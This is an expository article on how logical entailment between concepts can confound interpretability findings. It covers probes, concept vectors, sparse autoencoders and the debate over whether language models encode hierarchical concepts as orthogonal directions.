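# Logical entailment between probed concepts as a confound in interpretability

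## Concepts that entail one another, and the tools that look for them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart and work out what each part is for. In the other approach, they start with concepts people already have, such as "dog", "mammal" or "true", and search the network for whatever corresponds to them.

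A researcher who has found directions or components for "dog" and "mammal" in a network will want to compare them. Such comparisons reveal directions that nearly coincide, directions at right angles, and components that are inactive when others are active. But every dog is a mammal by definition, regardless of what the network has learned. When examples are labelled for both concepts, the labels contain this relation, and a method that relies on them can reproduce it even if the network does not represent it.

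One concept entails another when, by definition, anything that falls under the first must also fall under the second. The entailment confound is the error of crediting a model with learning a relation that the definitions of the two concepts already guarantee. Current language models correctly answer that dogs are mammals, so training clearly teaches them some relations of this kind. The open question is whether a given pattern inside the network is evidence that the model has learned one.

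### Activations, probes and concept vectors

As a network processes an input, each of its layers outputs a long list of numbers. That list is the layer's activation, and one can treat it as a vector $h$ in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries (2,048 in the small language model Gemma 2B). A common working assumption is that $h$ is roughly a sum of directions, one for each property of the input that the network represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write this as

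$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of a property such as "mentions a dog" and $w_i$ is its direction. Their survey deals mainly with networks that represent more properties than they have dimensions, so that the directions overlap and a reading of one picks up traces of the others. The entailment confound arises whether or not directions overlap.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a concept from activations. It computes a score

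$$s(h) = w^\top h + b$$

and a score above zero counts as a yes. If the probe does well on new examples, the concept is linearly readable from the activations. That is a weaker result than it sounds. Shi and colleagues note that networks with random weights already make a broad range of properties readable in this way, so a probe can succeed on a property that the trained network never uses.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that its score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) argues that even a perfect AUROC leaves open what the score measures. Klein compares two scores, $T$ and $T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Here $T$ is the target concept and $N$ is a nuisance, meaning an attribute distinct from the target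 whose presence can move the score, and both are coded as 0 or 1. The mixed score is at least 1 for every positive example and at most $\alpha$ for every negative one, so both scores rank perfectly. But the mixed score also changes when only the nuisance changes.

A concept vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept. The usual recipe subtracts the mean activation on other examples from the mean activation on examples of the concept:

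$$v_A = \bar{h}_{A} - \bar{h}_{\text{not } A}$$

There are several ways to compute a concept vector. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the "concept activation vector", which is found by training a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random counterexamples and taking the vector perpendicular to its boundary. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) subtracts an average over the mean activations of all the concepts under study. Every version requires a choice of examples to contrast with the concept, and that choice matters a great deal.

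Researchers usually compare two concept vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite ones. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), which works with attributes of celebrity faces such as "beard", treats a cosine near 1 as a sign of entangled concepts and a cosine near 0 as a sign of independence. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the weight vectors of separately trained probes to infer how the concepts relate. Separate training offers limited protection against confounding, because the labels of two probes can still constrain each other. Kim and colleagues had already noted that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often yield vectors far from orthogonal, which they called natural and expected.

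### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a separate small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active units drawn from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, one unit of the SAE. The encoder determines when a latent fires and how strongly, and the matching column of the decoder is the direction that the latent writes into the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises a sum of two terms, which *Latent Terms* (2026) gives in their standard form:

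$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared error term favors faithful reconstruction. The other term, the sparsity penalty, increases with latent activity and so pushes most latents to zero on any given input. In the version that Shi and colleagues describe, every decoder column has length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

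Shi and colleagues call an SAE's units "latents" rather than "features" because researchers using the method still have to show that these units match the network's own features. This caution is worth keeping because the SAE's objective, though it uses no labels, favours some ways of dividing up related concepts over others.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines terms for the most common kind of related concepts. Two features form a hierarchy if one, the child, never fires without the other, the parent. For concepts, the parent is the more general one, such as "mammal", and the child is a more specific one that entails it, such as "dog".

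### Four cells, some of them empty

For any two concepts, an item can fall under both, only under the first, only under the second, or under neither. These cases make up a four-cell table, and logicians can sort the relations between concepts by which cells are empty. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, do this for pairs of English expressions. There are 16 patterns of empty and filled cells. They set aside nine in which a concept applies to nothing or to everything, and seven remain. With both directions of the subset relation in one row, they are:

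| Relation | Example | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | hungry, hippo | filled | filled | filled | filled | 4 |
| Subset | crow, bird | filled | empty | filled | filled | 3 |
| Disjointness | cat, dog | empty | filled | filled | filled | 3 |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | filled | filled | filled | empty | 3 |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | empty | filled | filled | empty | 2 |
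| Equivalence | couch, sofa | filled | empty | empty | filled | 2 |

Every empty cell corresponds to an entailment. "Crow" entails "bird" because there are no crows that aren't birds, and "cat" entails "not a dog" because no cat is a dog. Negation and equivalence each involve two entailments, so only two of the four cells are filled.

"Independence" here means that all four combinations are logically possible, even if they occur at very unequal rates. Hungry hippos might be far more common than well-fed ones, but that would be a correlation, which a researcher can break by choosing other examples.

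In Klein's experiments, choosing more balanced training examples removed most of the probes' dependence on the nuisance concept. One setting used restaurant reviews, with the writer's opinion of the service as the target and the opinion of the food as the nuisance. The two opinions tend to go together, but many people like the food and dislike the service, so there are reviews with every combination. Klein first trained probes on reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. Among the probes for the language model Qwen2.5-7B that matched the best one in AUROC, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When Klein trained on reviews in which the opinions agreed half the time, the net shift for the near-best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. For the other attributes, which included gender as a nuisance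 for occupation, the net shift stayed within 8% of the gap in either direction. Some dependence on food remained, partly because the directions for food and service in the network lie close together.

No choice of examples can separate "dog" from "mammal", because every dog is a mammal. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to drawing causal conclusions from observational data, distinguishes combinations that happen to be missing from a dataset from combinations that cannot exist. A person born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy, so the effect of hysterectomy on such people is undefined, however large the sample. Similarly, the effect of being a dog on a network's activations is undefined when "mammal" is held at "no".

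An experimenter can also empty a cell on purpose, by leaving a combination of concepts out of the data. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, generated images of coloured shapes and trained one image classifier on each of three versions of the dataset. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, so that the concepts were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles were red, making red a subset of triangle, the vectors had a small positive cosine. When red and triangle always occurred together, making them equivalent in the data, the cosine was close to that of a concept with itself. Red squares are missing from the last two datasets but are still logically possible, so a researcher can test whether the network has merged the two concepts by showing it red squares.

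### A worked example with 1,000 items

Suppose a test set holds 100 dogs, 150 other mammals and 750 non-mammals. The "dog but not mammal" cell is empty. Suppose we then grade a perfect mammal detector as a dog detector. It gives 1 to every mammal and 0 to everything else.

There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a dog and a non-dog. In 75,000 of them the non-dog is not a mammal, and the dog scores higher. In the other 15,000 the non-dog is another mammal and the scores tie. Each tie counts as half a win, which adds 7,500 wins. The AUROC is therefore 82,500 / 90,000, or 0.917, and many papers would report that as a good dog probe. If the test includes only mammals, every pair ties and the AUROC drops to 0.5, the same as random guessing.

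The other mammals in this test, such as cats, are near misses, meaning examples of the parent concept that are not examples of the child. Only near misses can distinguish a dog detector from a mammal detector, and they are a minority in an ordinary test set. With 15 near misses instead of 150, and 885 non-mammals, the mammal detector would reach an AUROC of 0.992 as a detector of dogs. A high AUROC for a specific concept may therefore be due more to the rarity of near misses than to the probe's ability to detect that concept.

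Concept vectors have the same problem. Suppose a network has two features, $p$ for "mammal" and $c$ for "dog", which are orthogonal unit vectors. A dog produces the activation $p + c$, any other mammal produces $p$, and a non-mammal produces zero. We then apply the difference of means to these activations.

- For "mammal", the mean over the 250 mammals is $p + 0.4c$, since 40% of them are dogs. The mean over non-mammals is zero. The vector is $p + 0.4c$.
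- For "dog", the mean over dogs is $p + c$. The mean over the 900 non-dogs is $0.167p$, since one in six is a mammal. The vector is $0.833p + c$.

The cosine between the two vectors is

$$\frac{0.833 + 0.4}{\sqrt{1 + 0.4^2}\,\sqrt{0.833^2 + 1}} = 0.88$$

The network's representations of "dog" and "mammal" are orthogonal, and the high cosine comes from the make-up of the test set. For the same network, the cosine would be 0.64 if only 10 of the 250 mammals were dogs, and 1.00 if 240 were. A reader who took the cosine for a fact about the network would wrongly conclude that the two representations nearly coincide.

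It is tempting to look for a mix of examples that brings the cosine down to zero, as one can for correlated concepts. Let two concepts with orthogonal features agree on 90% of a balanced dataset, and their difference-of-means vectors have a cosine of 0.98. Let them agree on half of it, and the cosine is exactly 0. For dogs and mammals the general formula is

$$\cos = \frac{a + g}{\sqrt{1 + a^2}\,\sqrt{1 + g^2}}$$

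where $a$ is the share of mammals that are dogs and $g$ is the share of non-dogs that are not mammals. Both are above zero whenever the dataset contains any dogs and any non-mammals. Reweighting changes the size of the cosine but can never remove it.

Different contrasts recover the network's two features exactly. The mean over dogs minus the mean over other mammals is $(p + c) - p = c$, and the mean over other mammals minus the mean over non-mammals is $p$. The cosine between these vectors is 0. If the features had been at another angle, the two contrasts would have recovered that angle too. Kim and colleagues proposed a similar method, "relative" concept vectors, which contrast examples of one concept with examples of another instead of with random images. Nicolson and colleagues compared different negative examples in a network that classifies skin lesions. With random images as negatives,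 classifiers for the medical concepts reached accuracies of 50% to 65%. With images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracies rose to between 60% and 75%. The choice of negatives could also substantially change what a vector represented. Gangloff also finds that changing the contrast lets vectors from real language models carry information that ordinary concept vectors lack.

Even the corrected angle is not evidence that the network links "dog" to "mammal". In the imaginary network, the two features never interact, and dogs activate both only because every dog is also a mammal.

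The other relations in the four-cell table also affect the cosine. With negation, the two concepts swap positive and negative examples, so their difference-of-means vectors are opposites and the cosine is −1 for every network. With equivalence, the cosine is always 1. For disjoint concepts, it falls in between. Suppose every item is red, green or blue, in equal numbers, and the network's three colour features are orthogonal. The vector for "red" is then the red feature minus half the green and half the blue, and its cosine with the vector for "green" is −0.5.

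Nicolson and colleagues often found negative cosines between colours that exclude one another. They take the negative sign to mean that the model has incorporated the reasoning that the presence of red makes blue or green less likely. That may be so, but a network with no such reasoning can also give a negative cosine, because the negative examples for "red" include examples of the other colours. The sign alone is therefore weak evidence either way. The figure of −0.5 from the example above does not carry over to their results, because their images each contain several objects and they trained classifiers instead of subtracting means.

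### Where a pattern between related concepts can come from

A regular pattern between the representations of two related concepts has at least four possible explanations. Several can be true at once, and much of the disagreement in this literature is about how much each contributes.

The explanation that interests most people is that the model has learned the relation. Park, Choe and colleagues hold a view of this kind in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They argue that a language model represents a concept such as "bird" by keeping the direction for "animal" and adding a refinement at right angles to it. If the pattern is learned, it should weaken or vanish in a network with random weights and be absent for made-up categories.

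A pattern among probe vectors can come from the labels and the estimator (the procedure that turns labelled activations into vectors) rather than from the model. The 0.88 in the worked example comes entirely from the labels and the estimator. An estimator can also create a pattern among concepts that do not entail one another. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trains probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then applies Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which removes from each vector whatever it shares with the vectors before it. Afterwards no cosine exceeds 0.069 in size, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the orthogonality is a property of the model and not an artefact of processing. That does not follow, because Gram–Schmidt makes almost any set of vectors orthogonal. Only the cosines before orthogonalisation could have been evidence about the model. *Intricacies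 of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly objects to the work of Park and colleagues on the ground that nonsense categories show the same geometry.

Word statistics can also make related concepts look close. Texts about dogs share vocabulary with texts about mammals, so a table of word counts will place the two close together without a language model. Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that the tendency of closely related words to appear near one another in text is enough to produce hierarchical geometry. To control for this, researchers can use a word-statistics baseline, running the same analysis on word counts from the texts instead of on the model. Gangloff does this for every experiment that uses concept vectors. A match between model and baseline shows that word statistics are enough to produce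 the pattern. It is still hard to interpret, because the model may well have learned the relation from those same statistics.

For SAEs, the main suspected cause is the training objective. The sparsity penalty is lower when an SAE represents a dog with one latent than with separate latents for "dog" and "mammal". Chanin and colleagues argue that this leads to a failure they call feature absorption, in which the latent for the parent concept ("mammal") doesn't fire on examples of the child ("dog"). They reproduced it in artificial data whose features they had made orthogonal, just by letting one feature fire only when another did.

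## The view that models encode a hierarchy of concepts as orthogonal directions

Park and colleagues (ICLR 2025) make the most developed case for a learned relation. They claim that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement orthogonal to "animal". The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" should therefore have a clearly positive cosine.

### Which angles mean anything

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its final layer turns the text so far, $x$, into an activation $h(x)$. The model also stores one vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector. The softmax function turns the dot products of the two into probabilities for the next token:

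$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

Adding a vector $v$ to the activation therefore changes the log-odds of token $y_1$ against token $y_0$ by $v^\top(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0))$, whatever the text. The rest of the argument depends on this fact.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that angles are a problem in this setting. If we stretch every unembedding vector tenfold along one axis and shrink every activation tenfold along the same axis, the angles between unembedding vectors change, but the dot products between unembedding vectors and activations stay the same, and so do the predictions. Training depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it does not favor one set of angles over another.

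They address this by choosing an inner product, the rule for computing dot products and angles, that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely. Language and sex are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. This case is the independence row of the four-cell table. A causal inner product makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

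To estimate it, they assume that a random token's scores on two causally separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If there are also enough separable concepts to span the space, the covariance of the unembedding vectors determines the inner product up to one free scale per dimension. The authors acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these scales, and they set them all to 1. The result is a standard operation called whitening:

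$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - E[\gamma]\big)$$

Whitening centres the token vectors and rescales the space so that they vary equally in every direction. Ordinary angles between whitened vectors are then angles under the causal inner product.

### From nested word lists to a right angle

In the 2025 paper, Park and colleagues assign each concept the list of tokens that fall under it. One concept is subordinate to another if its list is a subset of the other's. This relation is entailment applied to words. For example, every token on the list for "mammal" is also on the list for "animal".

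Park and colleagues then define a vector as representing "animal" if adding any positive multiple of it to the activation makes an animal token more likely, without affecting any concept that is causally separable from "animal" or subordinate to it. In particular, adding the vector must not change the odds of mammal against bird. If it did, they argue, the vector would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal". In their conference talk, they give the example of the text "I have a", where adding the "animal" vector should favour "tiger" and "dog" over "flower" and "car", without favouring either animal over the other.

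The proof has four steps. Write $v_a$ for the vector of "animal" and $v_m$ for the vector of "mammal".

1. "Dog rather than cat" is subordinate to "animal", so adding $v_a$ cannot change the odds between those two words. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with $v_a$. The same reasoning gives all non-animal words a single, lower value.
2. A suitable choice of origin makes the lower value 0. A suitable choice of length makes the higher value equal to $\|v_a\|^2$. "Mammal" gets the same treatment.
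3. The difference $v_m - v_a$ now has one dot product with all mammals, a lower one with all other animals, and 0 with everything else. It therefore represents "mammal rather than some other animal".
4. That contrast is subordinate to "animal", so moving along $v_a$ must not affect it. The authors conclude that $v_a^\top(v_m - v_a) = 0$.

If "animal" is orthogonal to both "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal", it is also orthogonal to their difference, "bird minus mammal". It also follows by subtraction that refinements at successive levels are orthogonal to each other, so the vector for a concept deep in the hierarchy is a sum of orthogonal components.

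The first three steps are algebra, given vectors that meet the definition. The last step needs more, because the definition concerns probabilities. Stretching the space leaves every probability unchanged but changes the angle between $v_a$ and $v_m - v_a$, so the definition alone cannot fix that angle. The last step therefore relies on the causal inner product, which was originally defined only for concepts that vary freely and so does not cover "animal" and "mammal".

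Whitening closes most of this gap. For whitened tokens, the dot product of two concept vectors equals the covariance, across the vocabulary, of tokens' scores on those vectors. If the vectors meet the definition exactly, the scores only indicate which tokens are on each list, and the angle depends only on the sizes of the two nested lists. If 1% of the vocabulary were animals and 0.2% were mammals, the cosine between "animal" and the refinement would be −0.004. So once exact vectors exist, nested lists are enough to make the two directions nearly orthogonal.

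The main empirical assumption still needed is that such vectors exist. The paper predicts that training will produce only approximate ones. The scores of animal words should cluster around one value and those of other words around 0, with a spread that is small compared with the gap between the two values.

### The measurement on WordNet

The paper looked for these vectors using concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, from general to specific. The list for each concept holds all the words under it, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. The paper kept concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, which has about 256,000 tokens. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

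Their estimator is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. It starts from the mean of a concept's whitened token vectors, $E(g_w)$, and gives less weight to directions in which those tokens differ from one another:

$$\tilde g_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}E(g_w)}{\|\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}E(g_w)\|}, \qquad v_w = \big(\tilde g_w^\top E(g_w)\big)\,\tilde g_w$$

The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of the inverse for a matrix that may not have one. A shrinkage method also stabilises the covariance, because a category has far fewer tokens than the space has dimensions.

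"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tests whether the vectors exist by estimating each one from 70% of the concept's tokens and projecting the other 30% onto it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. For most concepts, held-out members average close to 1 and random words close to 0. The paper then shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "sandwich", and held-out members score close to 0. This shows that the labels and the estimator don't guarantee the original result, so it is good evidence that words in a WordNet category share a direction in Gemma. The test is somewhat easier to pass than it looks, because a random split can put "dog" in the training part and "Dogs" in the held-out part.

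They also calculated how adding a parent contrast would change the model's predictions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log-odds over all pairs of tokens.

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change for the subordinate contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
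| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the spread fits less well. The definition requires zero change for every pair, and a shift of 1.22 multiplies the odds of one mammal against one reptile by more than three. These figures also come from vectors estimated on the full token lists, which include the tokens used in the test.

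In the whitened space, the cosine between each parent vector and the corresponding child-minus-parent vector was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, so the vectors were nearly orthogonal. The results were largely the same for verbs and for the larger model LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were not close to 0, so anyone who measures ordinary angles between raw unembedding vectors should not expect to find this orthogonality.

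### Overlapping lists and the shuffled comparison

Park, the first author, agreed in a reply to critics on the forum LessWrong that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The second version of the paper added two baselines.

One baseline replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moves far from 0. The authors infer that the right angle is not just a by-product of high dimension, where most random vectors are nearly orthogonal. This inference is sound, because if $a$ and $b$ are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between $a - b$ and $b$ is −0.71. A value near 0 therefore requires some connection between parent and child, but a shared list of tokens is one such connection.

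The other baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors, as in the test on held-out tokens. Shuffling preserves set inclusion. In Park's example, the child might become "dog, sandwich, running" and the parent the same three words plus "France, scientist, diamond". When the authors estimated vectors from the full lists, all of a child's tokens were also among its parent's, and the cosine was close to 0 for both shuffled and real vectors. The right angle on full lists is therefore not evidence of a learned hierarchy, and the authors accept that set inclusion can produce it.

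Park and colleagues took a third measurement, in which they computed each concept's vector from its own independent 70% sample of tokens, so that a child's training tokens were no longer a subset of its parent's. Unlike the shuffled vectors, the real ones stayed close to orthogonal. Park and colleagues call a cosine of −0.2 "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions, and for two random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions it would be about nine standard deviations from 0. They conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

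This comparison is weaker than it appears. Independent samples still overlap, with an average of 70% of the child's training tokens also in the parent's sample, and shuffled vectors have nothing else in common. The child's dot product with the parent is therefore about 70% of the parent's squared length, but it must be 100% for the refinement (the child's vector minus the parent's) to be at a right angle to the parent. If we use plain means as the vectors, as the paper also does in an appendix, the expected cosine is −0.24 when the child has half as many tokens as the parent and −0.10 when it has a tenth as many. Sampling alone therefore produces a departure from 0 of the size the paper reports. Real categories are less affected because their words share a common direction, which hardly depends on which words are sampled. The test on held-out tokens had already established that common direction,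 and the shuffled comparison adds little about the angle of the refinement.

Sibling concepts offer better evidence. Birds and mammals are both animals, so by the theory their vectors share the "animal" component and should have a substantial cosine. In Gemma, cosines between concepts followed their distance in WordNet, including for siblings. After shuffling, parents and children remained similar because they still shared tokens, but siblings became nearly orthogonal. Set inclusion cannot explain the original similarity between siblings, since neither sibling's token list contains the other's, so something in the unembedding vectors must account for it. Nava and Wyart would attribute it to which words occur together in text.

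### Monitoring, steering and later work

Park and colleagues care about this geometry partly because it could make concepts easier to read from a model and to change. In their 2023 paper, they prove that a direction obtained from word pairs such as "king" and "queen" also works as a probe. They consider it better than a trained probe in one respect. If French text were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could also pick up maleness, whereas a direction built from matched word pairs would not. They also prove that adding a suitable vector to the activation steers one concept without disturbing those that can be varied independently of it. Under the causal inner product, the probe direction and the steering vector coincide, so word pairs are enough to construct both.

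The 2025 work extends this to cases where one concept entails another. Steering towards "animal" should not change how the model chooses among animals. A monitor for "mammal" could read only the refinement from "animal" to "mammal", which separates mammals from other animals such as birds. Park and colleagues also argue that sparse autoencoder latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would point in similar directions and be hard to separate, so they suggest looking for "animal" and the refinements instead.

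Whitening relies on the unembedding vectors, so the method applies only to the final layer, and the geometry of earlier layers remained an open problem. The method also handles only concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses both limits with Linear Hierarchical Encoding, which learns a linear map from a child concept's representation in an earlier layer to its parent's in a later one. It can handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". The paper distinguishes recovering or steering a parent relation from a stricter causal test of whether an edit is consistent with the wider hierarchy.

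Other recent work casts doubt on whether one vector per concept is enough. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models and measured how the representations of about 1,000 words moved when the surrounding sentence changed. Each word moved in its own way, and the main direction of movement accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. They regard steering with a single vector as a useful approximation that discards meaningful structure. This is compatible with the orthogonal geometry reported for unembedding vectors, because a token's unembedding vector is the same in every context. But it makes it less safe to assume that the same geometry holds in the activations that researchers usually probe.

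## The view that set inclusion and high dimension produce the same geometry

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong, Kayal and Schoots dispute this reading of the geometry. They argue that Park and colleagues' method gives right angles and polytopes for nearly any lists of words, even meaningless ones, and they call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

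The objection combines two mechanisms. The more damaging one is that a parent concept's word list contains its child's list, and averaging over nested lists can produce a right angle by itself. The other is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

### Nonsense categories, random vectors and emotions

Park and colleagues illustrate their theory with plots of Gemma's whole vocabulary, projected onto the plane that contains the vectors for "animal" and "mammal". Mammal words form a cluster separate from other animal words and from the rest of the vocabulary. Golechha and colleagues ran the published code on other inputs to test whether this pattern depends on real categories.

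The nonsense ablation used five lists of about 100 unrelated words each, generated by ChatGPT. One list began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Each list served as a child concept and the five together as the parent. The plots looked much like those for animals, with the same right angle, and the five categories formed a polytope.

In another ablation, they kept the animal lists but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. Both patterns appeared again. Since these vectors were untrained, the patterns must have come from the word lists, the whitening step and the estimator.

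*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier forum post, presented the emotion and nonsense ablations. A commenter suspected that ChatGPT's lists were not random enough and instead drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The polytopes appeared again but were smaller than the one for animals, and the right-angle plot was less crisp. The post's author agreed that most words on the nonsense lists were objects or organisms, so they do have something in common.

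These plots look convincing for any list of words because the plotted words were also used to compute the axes. Suppose the mean of 100 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions represents a category. If we scale the scores as Park and colleagues do, the 100 members score about 1 on that mean and other random vectors score about 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in both groups. The theory predicts the same scores for a real concept. Yet each member scores high only because it makes up a hundredth of the mean, and a new random vector added to the category after the mean is computed would score about 0.

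The emotion ablation is less successful. Golechha and colleagues used lists of words for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. They found the familiar right angle between "emotion" and "sadness", as expected, since sadness is an emotion. They were more troubled by a plot of joy words in the plane of "sadness" and "emotion", where joy looked unrelated to sadness. They argued that opposites should point in opposite directions, and that a transformation that makes them orthogonal is a poor basis for steering.

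Park replied that this plot contains no information about the vector for "joy", because nobody had estimated it. When Park estimated both vectors from the critics' own lists, the cosine between "joy" and "sadness" was 0.22, and the cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68. Neither pair is close to orthogonal. For random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, 0.22 would be about ten standard deviations from 0. The theory also predicts a positive cosine for two siblings that share an "emotion" component, although any words on both lists would raise it too.

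In a later email exchange, Park and colleagues added that some texts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two need not be anti-correlated. This seems right, and it doesn't rule out steering in both directions, since one can add or subtract the difference between the two vectors. The case against the geometry therefore rests on the nonsense lists and the random vectors.

### Nested lists are enough for a right angle

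Suppose every token has a vector of length 1 and all these vectors are orthogonal to one another. Let each concept's vector be the mean of its tokens. Take a parent $P$ with $n$ tokens and a child $C$ with $m$ tokens, all of which are also on the parent's list. In the dot product of the two means, only the $m$ shared tokens contribute:

$$v_P^\top v_C = \frac{m}{nm} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad v_P^\top v_P = \frac{n}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n}$$

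The two are equal, so

$$v_P^\top (v_C - v_P) = 0$$

A parent is at a right angle to the refinement that leads to its child whenever the child's word list is contained in the parent's, whatever the words mean.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the point with a made-up language of six tokens, a to f. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs" and the other three are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". If each concept's vector is the mean of its tokens' vectors, "blegg" is $(a+b+c)/3$. Its dot products with "lant" and with itself are both 1/3, so "blegg" is orthogonal to "lant minus blegg". Golechha and colleagues instead define "blegg" as the sum $a+b+c$, which makes the dot product 1 − 3 = −2, so the two are not orthogonal. "Blegg" is orthogonal to "lant minus nant" with either sums or means.

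The result holds even if the tokens are not orthogonal, as long as they all have the same length and every pair has the same dot product, because this adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. In an appendix, Park and colleagues derive an approximate version of the identity for random vectors and use it to explain why shuffling Gemma's vectors preserves the right angle.

The identity fails when the child is not inside the parent. If a fraction $f$ of the child's tokens are on the parent's list, the cosine between the parent and the refinement becomes

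$$\cos = -\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{n/m + 1 - 2f}}$$

| Share of the child's tokens that are on the parent's list | Parent list twice as long | Parent list ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| 50% | −0.35 | −0.16 |
| 0% | −0.58 | −0.30 |

In the made-up language, suppose we treat "d" as a child of "blegg", although it is a rube. The cosine is then −0.5.

These values involve no learning, so they are a problem for any control that breaks inclusion. Replacing the true parent with a randomly chosen concept moves the cosine far from 0 in Gemma, but it does the same for orthogonal tokens with no meaning. The replacement changes both the parent's meaning and its overlap with the child, and the change in overlap alone is enough to remove the right angle. Such a control therefore cannot distinguish a relation the model has learned from one the lists contain by definition.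 The shuffle on full lists is a useful control because it removes the meaning but keeps the nesting, and the right angle remains after it.

It does not follow that inclusion explains the right angle in the trained model. Real tokens within a category share directions, and then nesting no longer guarantees anything. Write $R$ for the parent's tokens that are not in the child. For any vectors at all, as long as the lists are nested and the vectors are means,

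$$v_P^\top(v_C - v_P) = \Big(1 - \frac{m}{n}\Big)\, v_P^\top(v_C - v_R)$$

The right angle appears only if the child's tokens and the parent's other tokens have the same average score on the parent's vector. Suppose half of all animal words are mammals, the mean mammal vector has length 1, and the mean vector of the other animals is orthogonal to it with a squared length of 0.1. The cosine between "animal" and "mammal minus animal" is then 0.82, although the lists are perfectly nested. A value near 0 in Gemma therefore means that mammals and other animals score about equally on the animal vector, but this is not very informative, since random vectors have the same property. The estimator that Park and colleagues use probably also moves the cosine toward 0, because it gives less weight to directions in which the parent's tokens differ, such as the direction from birds to mammals.

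Gangloff built vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "ring" from a separate set of texts for each concept, so parent and child shared no examples. Parent and refinement were not at right angles, even with the estimator of Park and colleagues. Lack of overlap may not be the only reason. Gangloff's vectors come from activations on whole texts, and most of the concept names span several tokens, whereas the original result concerns the unembedding vectors of single tokens.

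### How far high dimension carries the objection

If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could give all token vectors the same length and every pair the same dot product, and the identity would hold exactly. Gemma 2B has about 125 tokens per dimension, so it is far from meeting this condition.

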